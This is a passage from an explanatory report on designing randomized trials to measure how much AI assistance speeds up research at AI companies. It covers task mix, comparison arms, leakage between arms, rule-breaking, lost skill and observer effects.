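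Researchers spend much of an experiment waiting for computers. Suppose a researcher spends three hours setting up an experiment, waits 40 hours for it to run and spends two hours analysing the results. If AI cuts setup and analysis to one hour each, the researcher's working time falls from five hours to two, a speedup factor of 2.5, but the elapsed time falls only from 45 hours to 42, a factor of 1.07. The company should report both working time and elapsed time, and should give both arms the same priority for computing. It should also record how much computing each task uses, since an AI agent might save a researcher two hours by running 20 extra experiments.

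People do other tasks only because AI has made them easy. METR (2026) calls some of these "Cadillac tasks" in a post on how AI changes people's choice of tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, a more mathematical companion to that post, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write that one of them began making apps for himself once an AI model could build a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that he didn't value it much.

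Suppose a tool that displays experiment results would take 100 hours to write without AI and takes one hour with it. The speedup factor is 100. But if the team would have been willing to spend at most two hours on the tool, it has spent one hour to get something worth two.

The comparison arm shouldn't include such tasks, because someone would have to spend 100 hours on work that nobody thinks is worth that much time. Before the random assignment, the team could mark each task it would not do without AI. The company would leave these out of the main comparison, report how many hours staff spent on them with AI, and have reviewers rate their value, since some might be very valuable. But if staff marked too many tasks, the trial would lose those on which AI helps most, as it does when staff withhold tasks. A company that marked a third of its sample could not claim to have measured AI's effect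 on its research as a whole.

### How the mix of tasks changes the answer

Even if everyone agrees on how much AI speeds up each type of work, the overall speedup depends on how much of each type staff do. Suppose AI makes type A work, such as discussing results with colleagues, 1.1 times as fast and type B work, such as writing scripts, five times as fast. Before staff had AI, they did eight hours of A for every two hours of B. Once they have it, they choose work that would take four hours of A and 16 hours of B without it.

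| Mix of work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 8 hours of A, 2 of B | 10 | 8/1.1 + 2/5 = 7.7 | 1.3 |
| New: 4 hours of A, 16 of B | 20 | 4/1.1 + 16/5 = 6.8 | 2.9 |

Both results are correct. With AI, staff could do the work they used to do 1.3 times as fast, and their current work would take 2.9 times as long without AI. But staff are not producing 2.9 times as much value, because without AI they would not have chosen to do so much type B work.

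Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If chicken gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so the change they measure depends on whether they price last year's shopping or this year's. METR uses the economic theory of this problem to show that the gain in value should lie between the speedup on the old mix of tasks and the speedup on the new mix, if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. In one of METR's examples, the speedup is a factor of 1.67 on the old mix and 3 on the new mix, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

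The value gain in the example depends on how well one type of work can replace the other. Under constant elasticity of substitution, a standard economic assumption, the shift from the old mix to the new one implies a gain of about 1.8. The result could fall outside the range from 1.3 to 2.9 if staff misjudge where AI helps. METR warns that mistaken beliefs, or time spent learning a tool for later use, could make the speedup smaller on the new mix than on the old one.

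A rule should use the old mix for its main figure, because the new-mix figure can rise without any improvement in AI. If staff moved to two hours of A and 30 hours of B, the new-mix figure would rise from 2.9 to 4.1, even though the tool was no better at either. Cunningham (2025) argues that a series of METR's trials over time is hard to interpret for this reason, if AI changes which tasks developers choose.

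The old mix has the opposite weakness. If the tool made type B work 50 times as fast instead of five times, the old-mix speedup would rise only from 1.30 to 1.37. The company should therefore report the speedup for both mixes, which it can calculate from the same trial if it tests enough tasks of each type. The gain in value is probably above a legal threshold if the old-mix speedup is, and probably below it if even the new-mix speedup is. If the threshold lies between the two speedups, the regulator needs more evidence about value.

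For companies whose staff have used AI for years, the mix of tasks from before AI is out of date. The law could instead use the mix from a fixed quarter before the model under test arrived, and update it every few years. In the year of an update, companies would report results for both the old and new mixes, so the regulator could tell how much of any change came from the new mix.

### Which outcome to measure

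Hours of human attention are the best main outcome for most tasks, because AI assistance is supposed to save them and they don't depend on how busy the company's computers are. In a post on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) lists the kinds of time to record: prompting the AI, waiting for its output, checking it and writing code by hand. Measuring these times requires detailed data, such as editor logs or screen recordings. Waiting time should count only if the researcher does nothing else while waiting.

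Checking the AI's work needs particular care because it can limit the whole speedup. In the figures Lijo uses from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. If an expert spends that long reviewing every AI draft, even instant and perfect drafts cannot speed up the work by a factor of more than about 3.7.

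Elapsed time matters more if the regulator cares about how soon results arrive, but it can move in the opposite direction to working time. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that AI can reduce the average time a task takes while making a few tasks take much longer, and that those few hold up everything behind them. For one person doing tasks that arrive at random, the average wait before a task starts is

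λ·E[*S*²] / (2(1 − λ·E[*S*])),

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, *S* is the working time for a task, and E means the average. Suppose a task arrives every ten hours on average, and each takes eight hours without AI. The average wait is 16 hours, so a task takes 24 hours from arrival to completion. With AI, nine tasks in ten take four hours, but the tenth goes badly and takes 34. Average working time falls to seven hours, yet the average time from arrival to completion rises to almost 29.

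The number of tasks finished is easy to count but, like the number of pull requests, easy to inflate. A better measure is the share of a fixed list of tasks that each arm finishes by a deadline. For design and idea work, where a deadline often determines the time spent, quality scores from reviewers who don't know which arm produced the work are more useful.

The value of the work is the outcome closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is also the hardest to measure. In its survey of AI use, METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", so the answer depends heavily on who is asked. Reviewers could compare pairs of finished tasks and choose the one they would rather have, without knowing which arm of the trial each came from. But the value of a research result may not be clear for months, so these ratings should supplement the main estimate.

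### When the arms produce different quality

A time comparison is misleading if people work to different standards in the two arms of a trial. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it without checking it and finishes in six. The careless analyst saved more time, but someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later.

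Some of this later cost belongs in the trial. The company should keep counting a researcher's hours until a reviewer accepts the work, including time spent on corrections. An independent auditor should then check a random sample of accepted work from both arms for remaining faults. If the AI arm is faster but has more faults, the company can calculate a break-even cost:

minutes saved per task / extra faults per task.

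For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but leads to three extra faults per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if the average fault takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Those who had AI and some training in using it took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The break-even point was about 47 minutes per wrong answer, longer than the whole task took without AI. In AI research, a fault that spoils a week-long training run could easily waste more time than that.

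Reviewers should not know which arm the work came from, since their opinions of AI could affect their scores. The company would need to remove tool names and automatic messages, and put all code into the same format. Reviewers may still recognise AI's style, so the evaluator should ask them to guess the arm. If half the work comes from each arm and reviewers guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

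Even blind reviewers are inconsistent. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a METR study in which four developers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed automated tests, so tests alone are a weak standard of quality. But the developers also approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. A trial that reviewed only the AI arm would therefore count faults against AI that reviewers also find in human work. The same reviewers should judge both arms, and two of them should score some of the tasks independently to measure how often they disagree.

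A pass mark doesn't show how far work exceeds the required standard. If researchers use the time AI saves to write more thorough tests, the hours may barely change even though the result is better. Reviewers should therefore also score the quality of each finished task, and the company should report the difference in scores between the arms alongside the speedup.

### When people do not finish their tasks

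Leaving out unfinished tasks can make a speedup look like a slowdown. Suppose each arm has seven ordinary tasks and three difficult ones. Without AI, the ordinary tasks take 4 hours each and the difficult ones take 20. AI halves both, so the total falls from 88 hours to 44 and the true speedup factor is 2. If staff in the arm without AI give up on the three difficult tasks, the finished tasks average 4 hours without AI and 4.4 hours with it, so the measured speedup factor is 0.91.

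Researchers often leave out participants who didn't finish or tasks that failed completely. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a 20% time saving "among participants who completed the study tasks". *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found, after excluding tasks graded zero, that AI raised experts' grades for professional work. Either result could be biased if AI affected who finished or which tasks were graded zero.

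Excluding different participants can also change the size of the measured effect. Becker and colleagues found a 42% slowdown among developers who finished all their no-AI tasks, but a 21% slowdown among those who finished all their AI tasks. Few developers left tasks unfinished, so chance may explain much of the gap.

The company should instead keep every task in the arm to which the evaluator assigned it, and report how many tasks each arm finished. It should also set a time limit in advance. With a limit of 12 hours, staff in the example would stop work on the three difficult no-AI tasks, and the company would count each as 12 hours. The estimated speedup would be 64/44 = 1.45. This is too low, but it correctly shows that AI sped up the work. Because only the no-AI arm had reached the limit, the regulator would know that the true figure was higher.

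The median, or middle, task time can give a second estimate. If the company ranks the unfinished tasks as the slowest, the medians in the example are four hours without AI and two with it, which gives the correct factor of 2. This works if fewer than half the tasks in each arm are unfinished and the unfinished ones would have taken longer than the median. The ratio of medians won't always match the speedup in total hours, because AI may help more with long tasks than with short ones.

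Some tasks drop out for reasons unrelated to AI. Of the 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped in METR's 2025 trial, five were no longer relevant and three had been done by someone else. A task that proves too hard should stay in the analysis as unfinished. The company could exclude a task that a change of plan has made pointless, but only if the person deciding doesn't know which arm the task is in. The company should also compare how often it excludes tasks in each arm, because tasks assigned to be done without AI may wait longer and so have more time to become irrelevant.

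## Setting up the comparison group and keeping the arms apart

Once a regulator has chosen the tasks and the outcome, it has to specify which tools the comparison arm may use. METR's 2025 trial banned generative AI but allowed search engines. A similar ban is harder to write for a company where AI produces most of the code, and researchers who follow it may still benefit from their colleagues' use of AI.

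### What "without AI" means at an AI company

Researchers who run trials of AI assistance don't agree on what the comparison arm should have. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or were running one in mid-2025, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Some trials limited the comparison arm to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that people in a comparison arm always have some technology, so the result is relative to it. Before Copilot, for example, programmers already had simpler forms of autocomplete.

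A ban on AI would have to cover tools that staff may hardly notice, such as AI summaries in search results and automatic comments on their code. It couldn't cover every use of AI, because these researchers study AI. Someone testing a new model has to run it, and many experiments use one model to grade another's answers or to generate training data. A workable rule would allow AI where the task requires a model's output, and ban it for planning the work, writing code and interpreting results. The company should settle borderline cases before the random assignment, so that nobody can reclassify a banned use as part of the experiment midway through a difficult task.

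Even under a strict ban, people in the comparison arm would use code, documents and internal tools that AI had helped to write. The trial can therefore measure what AI adds to a task now, but not how the company would have worked if it had never had AI.

### Four possible comparison arms

Suppose a task takes 2.5 hours with a company's newest internal model, working as an agent that can edit files and run experiments by itself. The speedup factor depends on what the comparison arm uses:

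| Comparison arm | Hours | Speedup factor | What the factor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 10 | 4.0 | AI's total effect on the task |
| Newest model as a chat assistant, without agents | 6 | 2.4 | What autonomous agents add to chat |
| Last year's model, with last year's tools | 5 | 2.0 | What a year of AI progress adds |
| Current public model, with agents | 4 | 1.6 | What the company gains from its unreleased model |

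Only a comparison with the no-AI arm measures total uplift. Comparisons with the other arms give smaller uplift factors, because people in those arms already have much of AI's benefit, but they can answer narrower questions. A regulator considering limits on autonomous agents would want to know how much agents add beyond chat. A regulator worried that a company might pull ahead with a model nobody else can use would want the comparison with the current public model.

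The comparison with last year's model is especially easy to misread. In METR's survey of AI use, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. If they were right, AI's total contribution would keep growing, but the gain over the previous year's tools would fall from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25. A regulator that saw only the yearly comparison might conclude that the risk was receding. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large overall change.

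The regulator could multiply the yearly factors to recover the total change, but this would also compound their errors. If leakage made each year's factor 10% too low, the product would be 41% too low after five years. The company would also have to keep each old model running with its old tools.

A trial that compares two models is much easier to staff. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8. METR published the result as a research note, which had less review than its usual research posts.

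Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, a requirement that had been the main obstacle in METR's follow-up trial. But the factor of 1.8 leaves out whatever help Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would have been without AI, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast.

A regulator should probably require a comparison between the newest internal model and the current public one whenever a company introduces a major model, and a smaller no-AI trial every year or two. In the table's example, the no-AI trial would measure a speedup of 10/4 = 2.5 from the public model. Multiplying this by the newest model's 1.6 speedup over the public model gives its total speedup of 4 over no AI. This works only if both trials cover the same kinds of tasks.

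### How AI's benefit reaches the comparison arm

Many of the interviewees' trials took place in settings where AI was hard to keep out. Paskov and colleagues use "spillovers" for benefits of AI that reach the comparison arm indirectly, and "contamination" for that arm's direct use of forbidden tools. The term "contamination" often covers both, since both usually make the measured effect too small.

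The shared codebase is probably the main indirect route for AI assistance to reach the comparison arm, since people there can use code and documentation that others produce with AI during the trial. Code that AI wrote before the trial is less of a problem because both arms have it. The company could give each comparison task a copy of the codebase from the day the trial began. This would suit tasks that last a few days, but after several weeks the finished work would be hard to merge with everyone else's.

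AI help can also reach the comparison arm through colleagues, because a researcher barred from using AI can ask someone who might get the answer from AI. The interviewees thought such spillovers were especially likely in close groups like labs and workplaces. Banning researchers from talking to colleagues would make the work unrealistic, but the company could ask people to answer questions from the comparison arm without consulting AI.

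Code review can bias the result in either direction. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. UA.News reports in *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* that by March 2026, 80% of these firms used some AI in code review, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If an AI reviewer finds a bug in the comparison arm's code, it saves the developer time, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

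But AI also creates more work for reviewers. After firms introduced agents, the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. The firms did not adopt AI at random, so these figures may partly reflect other differences between them. If people in the comparison arm have to review the AI arm's code, their own tasks will take longer, and AI will look more useful than it is. A company could avoid both problems by having a separate group review both arms' work with the same tools.

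People also carry habits from one task to the next. If an AI assistant shows a researcher a quicker way to find out why a training run is slow, the researcher can use that method by hand on a no-AI task. The time saved would then count toward the comparison arm, even though it came from AI.

Some participants break the rules. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because patients who are not given the drug usually cannot get it elsewhere. Breaches were rare in METR's 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues found three in screen recordings, and at least one appeared accidental.

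Cheating can be more common when nobody is recording screens. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) estimates that 13% of the comparison group in an online experiment used AI. For 6%, the researchers found direct evidence, such as pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation. They suspected another 7% because these people had left the experiment's page and their text had grown as abruptly as that of people given AI. Anyone who read an answer on a phone and typed it out slowly would have escaped both checks.

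### How much leakage shrinks the result

Leakage is easiest to calculate using the logarithm of task time. If AI speeds up a task by a true factor *s*, it reduces the log time by log *s*. If a share *c* of that reduction also reaches the comparison arm, the gap between the arms is only (1 − *c*) log *s*. The trial therefore measures a factor of

*s*^(1 − *c*).

With a true factor of 2 and 30% leakage, the result is 2^0.7 = 1.62. Larger speedups lose more:

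| True factor | Measured with 10% leakage | With 30% leakage | With 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.09 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 7.94 | 5.01 | 3.16 |

The formula is exact for average log time. For total hours, the loss depends on how the benefit reaches the comparison arm. If tasks were of equal length and people secretly used AI on 30% of the comparison tasks, halving the time for each, the arm's total hours would fall by 15%. The measured speedup factor would then be 0.85/0.5 = 1.70 rather than 2.

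A regulator that knew the amount of leakage could calculate the true factor from the trial's result, but it will usually have only a rough idea of the leakage. If the measured factor is 1.62 and leakage could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the true factor could be from about 1.7 to 2.6. Ordinary statistical uncertainty adds to this range.

Rising leakage can also make an increase in AI's effect look like a decline. Suppose the true factor rises from 2 to 3 over two years, while leakage rises from 10% to 50% because AI has spread further into the company's shared tools. The measured factor would fall from 1.87 to 1.73. A company should therefore estimate leakage in every trial, using the same method each time.

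### Preventing and detecting leakage

People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed several ways to keep AI out of the comparison arm. Researchers could block AI websites, hand out restricted laptops, or schedule the two arms at different times. They could also monitor AI use, or let participants admit after the trial, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Several interviewees thought it better to give participants a reason to comply than to rely on catching violations. But Paskov and colleagues warn that rewarding good performance also gives the comparison arm a reason to cheat.

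An AI developer can keep the arms apart more easily than most employers can, because its staff probably do much of their AI-assisted work through company accounts. It can turn off access for a particular task and check the logs of requests to its models. It cannot see whether staff use AI on their own phones. An amnesty for those who admit to this would help if they reported to an outside evaluator, since few people would tell their manager that they had broken the rules.

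The company must also keep the AI arm's tools constant, or at least record every change. One interviewee found that a public model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update. A developer can prevent such changes in its own models by using the same version throughout the trial.

No combination of these measures will stop all leakage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI's chemical and biological risks, says that evaluators usually cannot prevent every breach but should generally report what they did to limit breaches. A mandate could also require an estimate of the share of comparison tasks on which people used AI.

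### Randomizing tasks, days, people or teams

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how people in the trial affect one another. In an AI company, a unit that reduces leakage may make it harder to get people to take part:

| Unit | Leakage between people | Carry-over within a person | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
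| Task | High, because both arms share code and colleagues | High, because people switch between arms | Staff may withhold or postpone no-AI tasks |
| Day | High | High, especially if agents work overnight | Staff may save hard work for AI days |
| Person | Moderate to high within a team | Low once the trial has begun | Some people will decline weeks without AI |
| Team | Lowest, though teams still share code | Low once the trial has begun | A whole team or its manager may object |

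Randomizing tasks lets the company compare each researcher's work with and without AI, and nobody has to give up AI completely. Developers in METR's study kept the most AI-friendly tasks out of the trial. Staff cannot do this if an outside evaluator draws the tasks from the company's tracker, but they can still put off the no-AI tasks until the trial is over.

Randomizing by day is easy to administer because the company can turn the tools on and off for everyone at once. But many research tasks last longer than a day. A researcher could start an agent on Tuesday evening and have the finished work on Wednesday morning, when they are supposed to be working without AI. Two-week periods would reduce this problem. Ignoring the first two working days of each period would reduce it further, but the company would lose a fifth of its data.

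If each person stays in one arm, nobody can carry habits between arms during the trial. METR has considered this design and expects it to reduce selection effects among tasks but worsen them among developers, because developers in the no-AI arm would lose AI for all their tasks. The design would also make the estimate less precise. Randomizing whole teams reduces leakage further, but a company may have only a dozen suitable teams, and teammates tend to resemble one another, so the trial would need more people for the same precision.

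A company can measure the leakage by randomizing both teams and the people within them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment that did this with physicians and their patients. The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of the physicians to an exposed group and the rest to an unexposed group. They then gave chatbot access to a random half of the exposed physicians' patients and to none of the unexposed physicians' patients. Comparing patients without the chatbot in the two groups shows whether physicians changed their behaviour after seeing patients who had used it.

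An AI company could use the same design for a new internal model. It would choose two thirds of its teams at random and give the model to a random half of the researchers in each. Suppose the average task then takes:

- 10 hours for researchers with the new model;
- 16 hours for their teammates without it;
- 20 hours for researchers in teams where nobody has it.

The comparison within teams gives a factor of 1.6 and the comparison with the separate teams gives 2, so colleagues' use of the model has sped up the teammates by a factor of 20/16 = 1.25. If the teammates had taken 22 hours instead, that would suggest the new model was adding to their work, for example by producing more code to review. With 12 teams, though, the estimate of leakage would depend on only four unexposed teams, and one unusually slow team could distort it.

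This design is probably best for comparing a new model with the current one. The comparison group only has to wait for the model, and the guidelines recommend offering it to them after the trial. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study noted that companies often release new technology in stages anyway, which makes a trial fairly cheap. The company would need to choose the order by lottery, because managers would otherwise tend to give the model first to the teams they expected to benefit most.

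Randomizing tasks over a short period would be more practical for the no-AI comparison. More of AI's benefit would spill over into the no-AI tasks, but fewer researchers would refuse to take part.

### Analysing a trial in which people broke the rules

When people in the comparison arm use AI, routinely dropping their tasks or counting them in the AI arm undoes the randomization, because people don't choose at random which tasks to cheat on. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers moved a developer to the AI group after finding that the developer had used AI against the rules. One such move may make little difference.

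Suppose each arm has 100 tasks. Without AI, 90 of them take 10 hours each and the other 10 take 30 hours each. AI halves the time each task takes. People in the comparison arm, who are not supposed to use AI, secretly use it on all of the 30-hour tasks but on none of the others.

| Treatment of the ten secret AI tasks | Average hours, comparison arm | Average hours, AI arm | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
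| Nobody cheats | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Keep them in the comparison arm | 10.5 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Exclude them | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Move them to the AI arm | 10 | 6.8 | 1.47 |

Keeping every task in its assigned arm gives a factor that is too low, but the two attempted corrections lower it further because they remove the hardest tasks from the comparison arm and leave equally hard ones in the AI arm. Removing people who break the rules, as some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested, can cause the same problem.

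The main analysis should therefore follow the assigned arms, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. The guidelines recommend this, with a separate estimate of the effect on those who complied as a check. As in the Copilot trials, the simplest such estimate divides by take-up, which here is the difference in AI use between the arms:

hours saved per task / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the comparison arm).

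In the example, the AI arm saves 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 hours per task. The AI arm used AI on every task and the comparison arm used it on 10% of tasks, so the estimated saving from using AI is 4.5/0.9 = 5 hours per task. This is correct for the ordinary tasks, which AI cuts from 10 hours to 5. The estimate leaves out the hard tasks, on which AI saves 15 hours each, because people in both arms used AI on those. It also doesn't correct for help from colleagues or shared code.

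In the labelled recordings from METR's 2025 trial, developers used AI on about 84% of tasks in the AI arm and 6% in the comparison arm, a difference of 78 percentage points. Dividing the trial's 19% slowdown, in log terms, by 0.78 gives a slowdown of about 25% on tasks where the assignment determined whether a developer used AI. These shares leave out AI autocomplete, which developers in the AI arm used on most tasks, so the estimate is rough.

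If the trial is meant to measure the effect of having AI available, as METR's was, the company should correct for secret AI use in the comparison arm but not for people in the AI arm who choose to work without it.

### Staff who refuse to work without AI

METR's follow-up to its first trial did go ahead. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it reports that METR could not repeat the trial because developers refused to take part.

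Refusals could still change a company's result a great deal. Suppose 120 of its 200 researchers agree to a trial, in which AI speeds them up by a factor of 1.5. If AI would speed up the other 80 by a factor of 3, the average for all 200, calculated on log time, is 1.5^0.6 × 3^0.4 = 1.98. If it would not speed them up at all, the average is 1.28. The trial cannot show which average is right because it has no data on the 80 who refused.

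The company should at least ask everyone to agree before it assigns the arms. Refusals will then change whom the result describes, but the two arms will still be comparable. If it assigned the arms first, most refusals would probably come from the comparison arm. The people left in that arm would tend to be those who worked well without AI, so the AI would look less useful than it was. A company that can record completion times for everyone could also keep refusers in their assigned arm and treat their use of AI as non-compliance.

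Pay and shorter periods without AI may persuade some researchers to take part. Giving the comparison group a weaker AI instead of none would probably persuade more, since a researcher who won't spend a week without AI may accept a week with last year's model. The sample would then be more representative, but the trial would no longer measure the total uplift from AI.

### Staff who have lost the skill

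People who have relied on AI for a year or two may be slower without it than they were before they had it. One developer in METR's follow-up compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that such a decline could account for part of a measured speedup from AI.

Suppose a task took a researcher ten hours before AI. It now takes five hours with AI, or 12.5 hours without it because the researcher is out of practice. A trial would measure a speedup factor of 12.5/5 = 2.5, but the researcher is only 10/5 = 2 times as fast as before AI. The factor of 2.5 is right for predicting how much research would slow if a regulator suddenly banned AI assistance, while 2 is right for judging how much AI has sped up research since it arrived.

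Lost skill makes the measured speedup larger than the gain over pre-AI work, while leakage makes it smaller. The two effects could partly cancel, but a regulator has no reason to expect them to be equal.

No one knows how much skill experienced AI researchers have lost. In Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar Python library, people learned less when they had AI, but learning less is different from forgetting something they already knew. Researchers could also do worse without AI for other reasons. AI-written code may be harder to change by hand because nobody on the team wrote it, and recent hires may never have done the job without AI.

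Some of the loss may be temporary. A researcher who hasn't written code by hand for months might be slow on the first day and much faster after a week. The company could give the comparison arm a few days of practice before the main measurements and report task times from that period separately. The practice times would suggest how fast researchers would work just after a ban, and the later times would be closer to the speed they could sustain without AI.

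To track the loss of skill over several years, the company could use the tasks in the shared library that stay the same from one trial to the next. If tasks that took ten hours without AI in 2027 took twelve in 2029, staff would be taking 1.2 times as long. The change might reflect new hires rather than lost skill, so the company should also compare the times of people who took part in both years, giving each person library tasks they had not done before.

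## Allowing for observed staff and for firms with a stake in the result

Even if a company kept AI out of the comparison arm completely, its researchers might work differently because they would know that someone was timing them and whether they were allowed AI on each task. The company would also have reasons to prefer one result over another. Either problem can push the speedup factor up or down, and adding more tasks to the trial would not correct for it.

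### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In 1924, the US National Research Council began experiments there to test whether better lighting made workers more productive. Textbooks later said that output rose after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights. The usual explanation was that the workers were responding to the attention.

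In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed lighting data that most experts believed no longer existed, and called the famous accounts of the data "entirely fictional". The records, which they found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, cover three rooms of women who mainly wound coils and assembled relays for telephone exchanges. The factory changed its lights on Sundays, so workers first used the new lighting on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low.

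They did find weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, even after adjusting for long-term trends. But this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Output had also risen in two rooms after the lighting experiments there ended, so something else may have been making the whole factory more productive. Workers responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the experimenters controlled and told them about, than to changes in daylight. Even so, a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

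### How much observation changes behaviour elsewhere

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behaviour. All but one were in health. Fourteen had yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient took a screening test, and combining them gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of people would normally do something, that ratio means 54% would do it when taking part in a study.

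The five randomized trials among the fourteen gave a smaller ratio of 1.06, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.14, so they don't clearly show any effect. The eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were in a study gave 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41). Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect.

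Some of the individual studies are more informative than their average result. In one, hospital staff cleaned their hands 45% of the times they should have when they knew someone was watching and 29% when they didn't, although the observers' methods also differed between the two periods. In another, academic peer reviewers wrote equally good reviews whether or not they had been told they were in a study. Peer review is much more like AI research than handwashing is, but the reviewers weren't racing to meet a deadline and had no favourite tool to defend.

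A third study found that patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on consultations. The improvement disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations. If AI researchers also get used to being studied, a company could leave the first few tasks out of its analysis. That would be easier in a long trial than in one lasting two weeks.

None of these figures can be used to correct the results of a productivity trial. An odds ratio for a yes-or-no choice doesn't convert into hours of work, and the review found no typical value.

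### When observation biases the comparison

A large Hawthorne effect need not bias the result of a randomized trial if it is the same in both arms. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data indicated a decrease, which made them wonder whether the trial itself had changed behaviour. If it had changed behaviour equally in both arms, the difference between them would still measure the effect of the posters and pamphlets.

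Suppose a task normally takes nine hours without AI and six hours with it, a speedup factor of 1.5. The table shows how staff could change the result by working 10% faster or slower than usual:

| Response to the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Both arms take 10% less time | 8.1 | 5.4 | 1.50 |
| Only the no-AI arm takes 10% less | 8.1 | 6 | 1.35 |
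| Only the no-AI arm takes 10% more | 9.9 | 6 | 1.65 |
| Only the AI arm takes 10% less | 9 | 5.4 | 1.67 |

An equal increase in effort cancels out only if it shortens both times by the same percentage. This may fail for elapsed time, because observing staff doesn't make their AI agents run faster. If the six hours with AI consist of two hours of human work and four hours of waiting for an agent, cutting the human work time by 10% reduces the total to only 5.8 hours. The same cut reduces the no-AI task from nine hours to 8.1, so the measured factor drops from 1.5 to 1.4 even though effort rose equally in both cases. Measuring hours of human attention avoids this problem because it excludes the time spent waiting.

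Staff may also respond differently in the two arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways this can happen. People without AI may work harder to prove they can keep up (compensatory rivalry), or they may resent losing the tool and stop trying (resentful demoralization). People with AI may put in extra effort because they guess that the researchers expect them to do well, or because the tool is new and exciting.

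These reactions could be unusually strong at an AI company, where some participants will have helped build the tool. Many will also own shares whose value depends on what investors believe about the company's AI. Participants might want to help their employer avoid regulation by working quickly without AI, or impress investors by working quickly with it. Others may want their employer regulated more strictly. It is hard to predict which motive would have the most effect, and this could change from year to year with the politics.

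Researchers will know whether they have an AI assistant, but a trial that compares a new internal model with the current public one could hide which model each person has. This is another advantage of that comparison. The company could give both models the same interface and label them A and B. Some researchers would recognise the newer model from its answers, so the evaluator should ask everyone afterwards to guess which one they had.

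### What METR checked in its 2025 trial

Developers in METR's 2025 trial could easily guess what METR was studying, because the address of the application form contained the words "ai-speedup". AI slowed them down, even if they tried to produce the speedup that the name suggested.

Becker and colleagues listed overuse of AI and the order of tasks as possible explanations, but not extra effort on the no-AI tasks. Their screen recordings provide some evidence about effort, because they show that developers spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they had AI. The developers may have been less focused, or just waiting for the AI.

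METR also asked developers to rate the effort each task required, from 1 to 5, but a high rating could mean either a hard task or a determined developer. In exit interviews, METR asked how focused developers had been compared with their normal work, and whether time tracking or recording had affected them. It did not ask every developer every question, and some interviews took place about six weeks after the last task. Developers broadly said the changes to their routine hadn't affected them much. But they had misjudged whether AI was speeding them up, so they may have misjudged this too.

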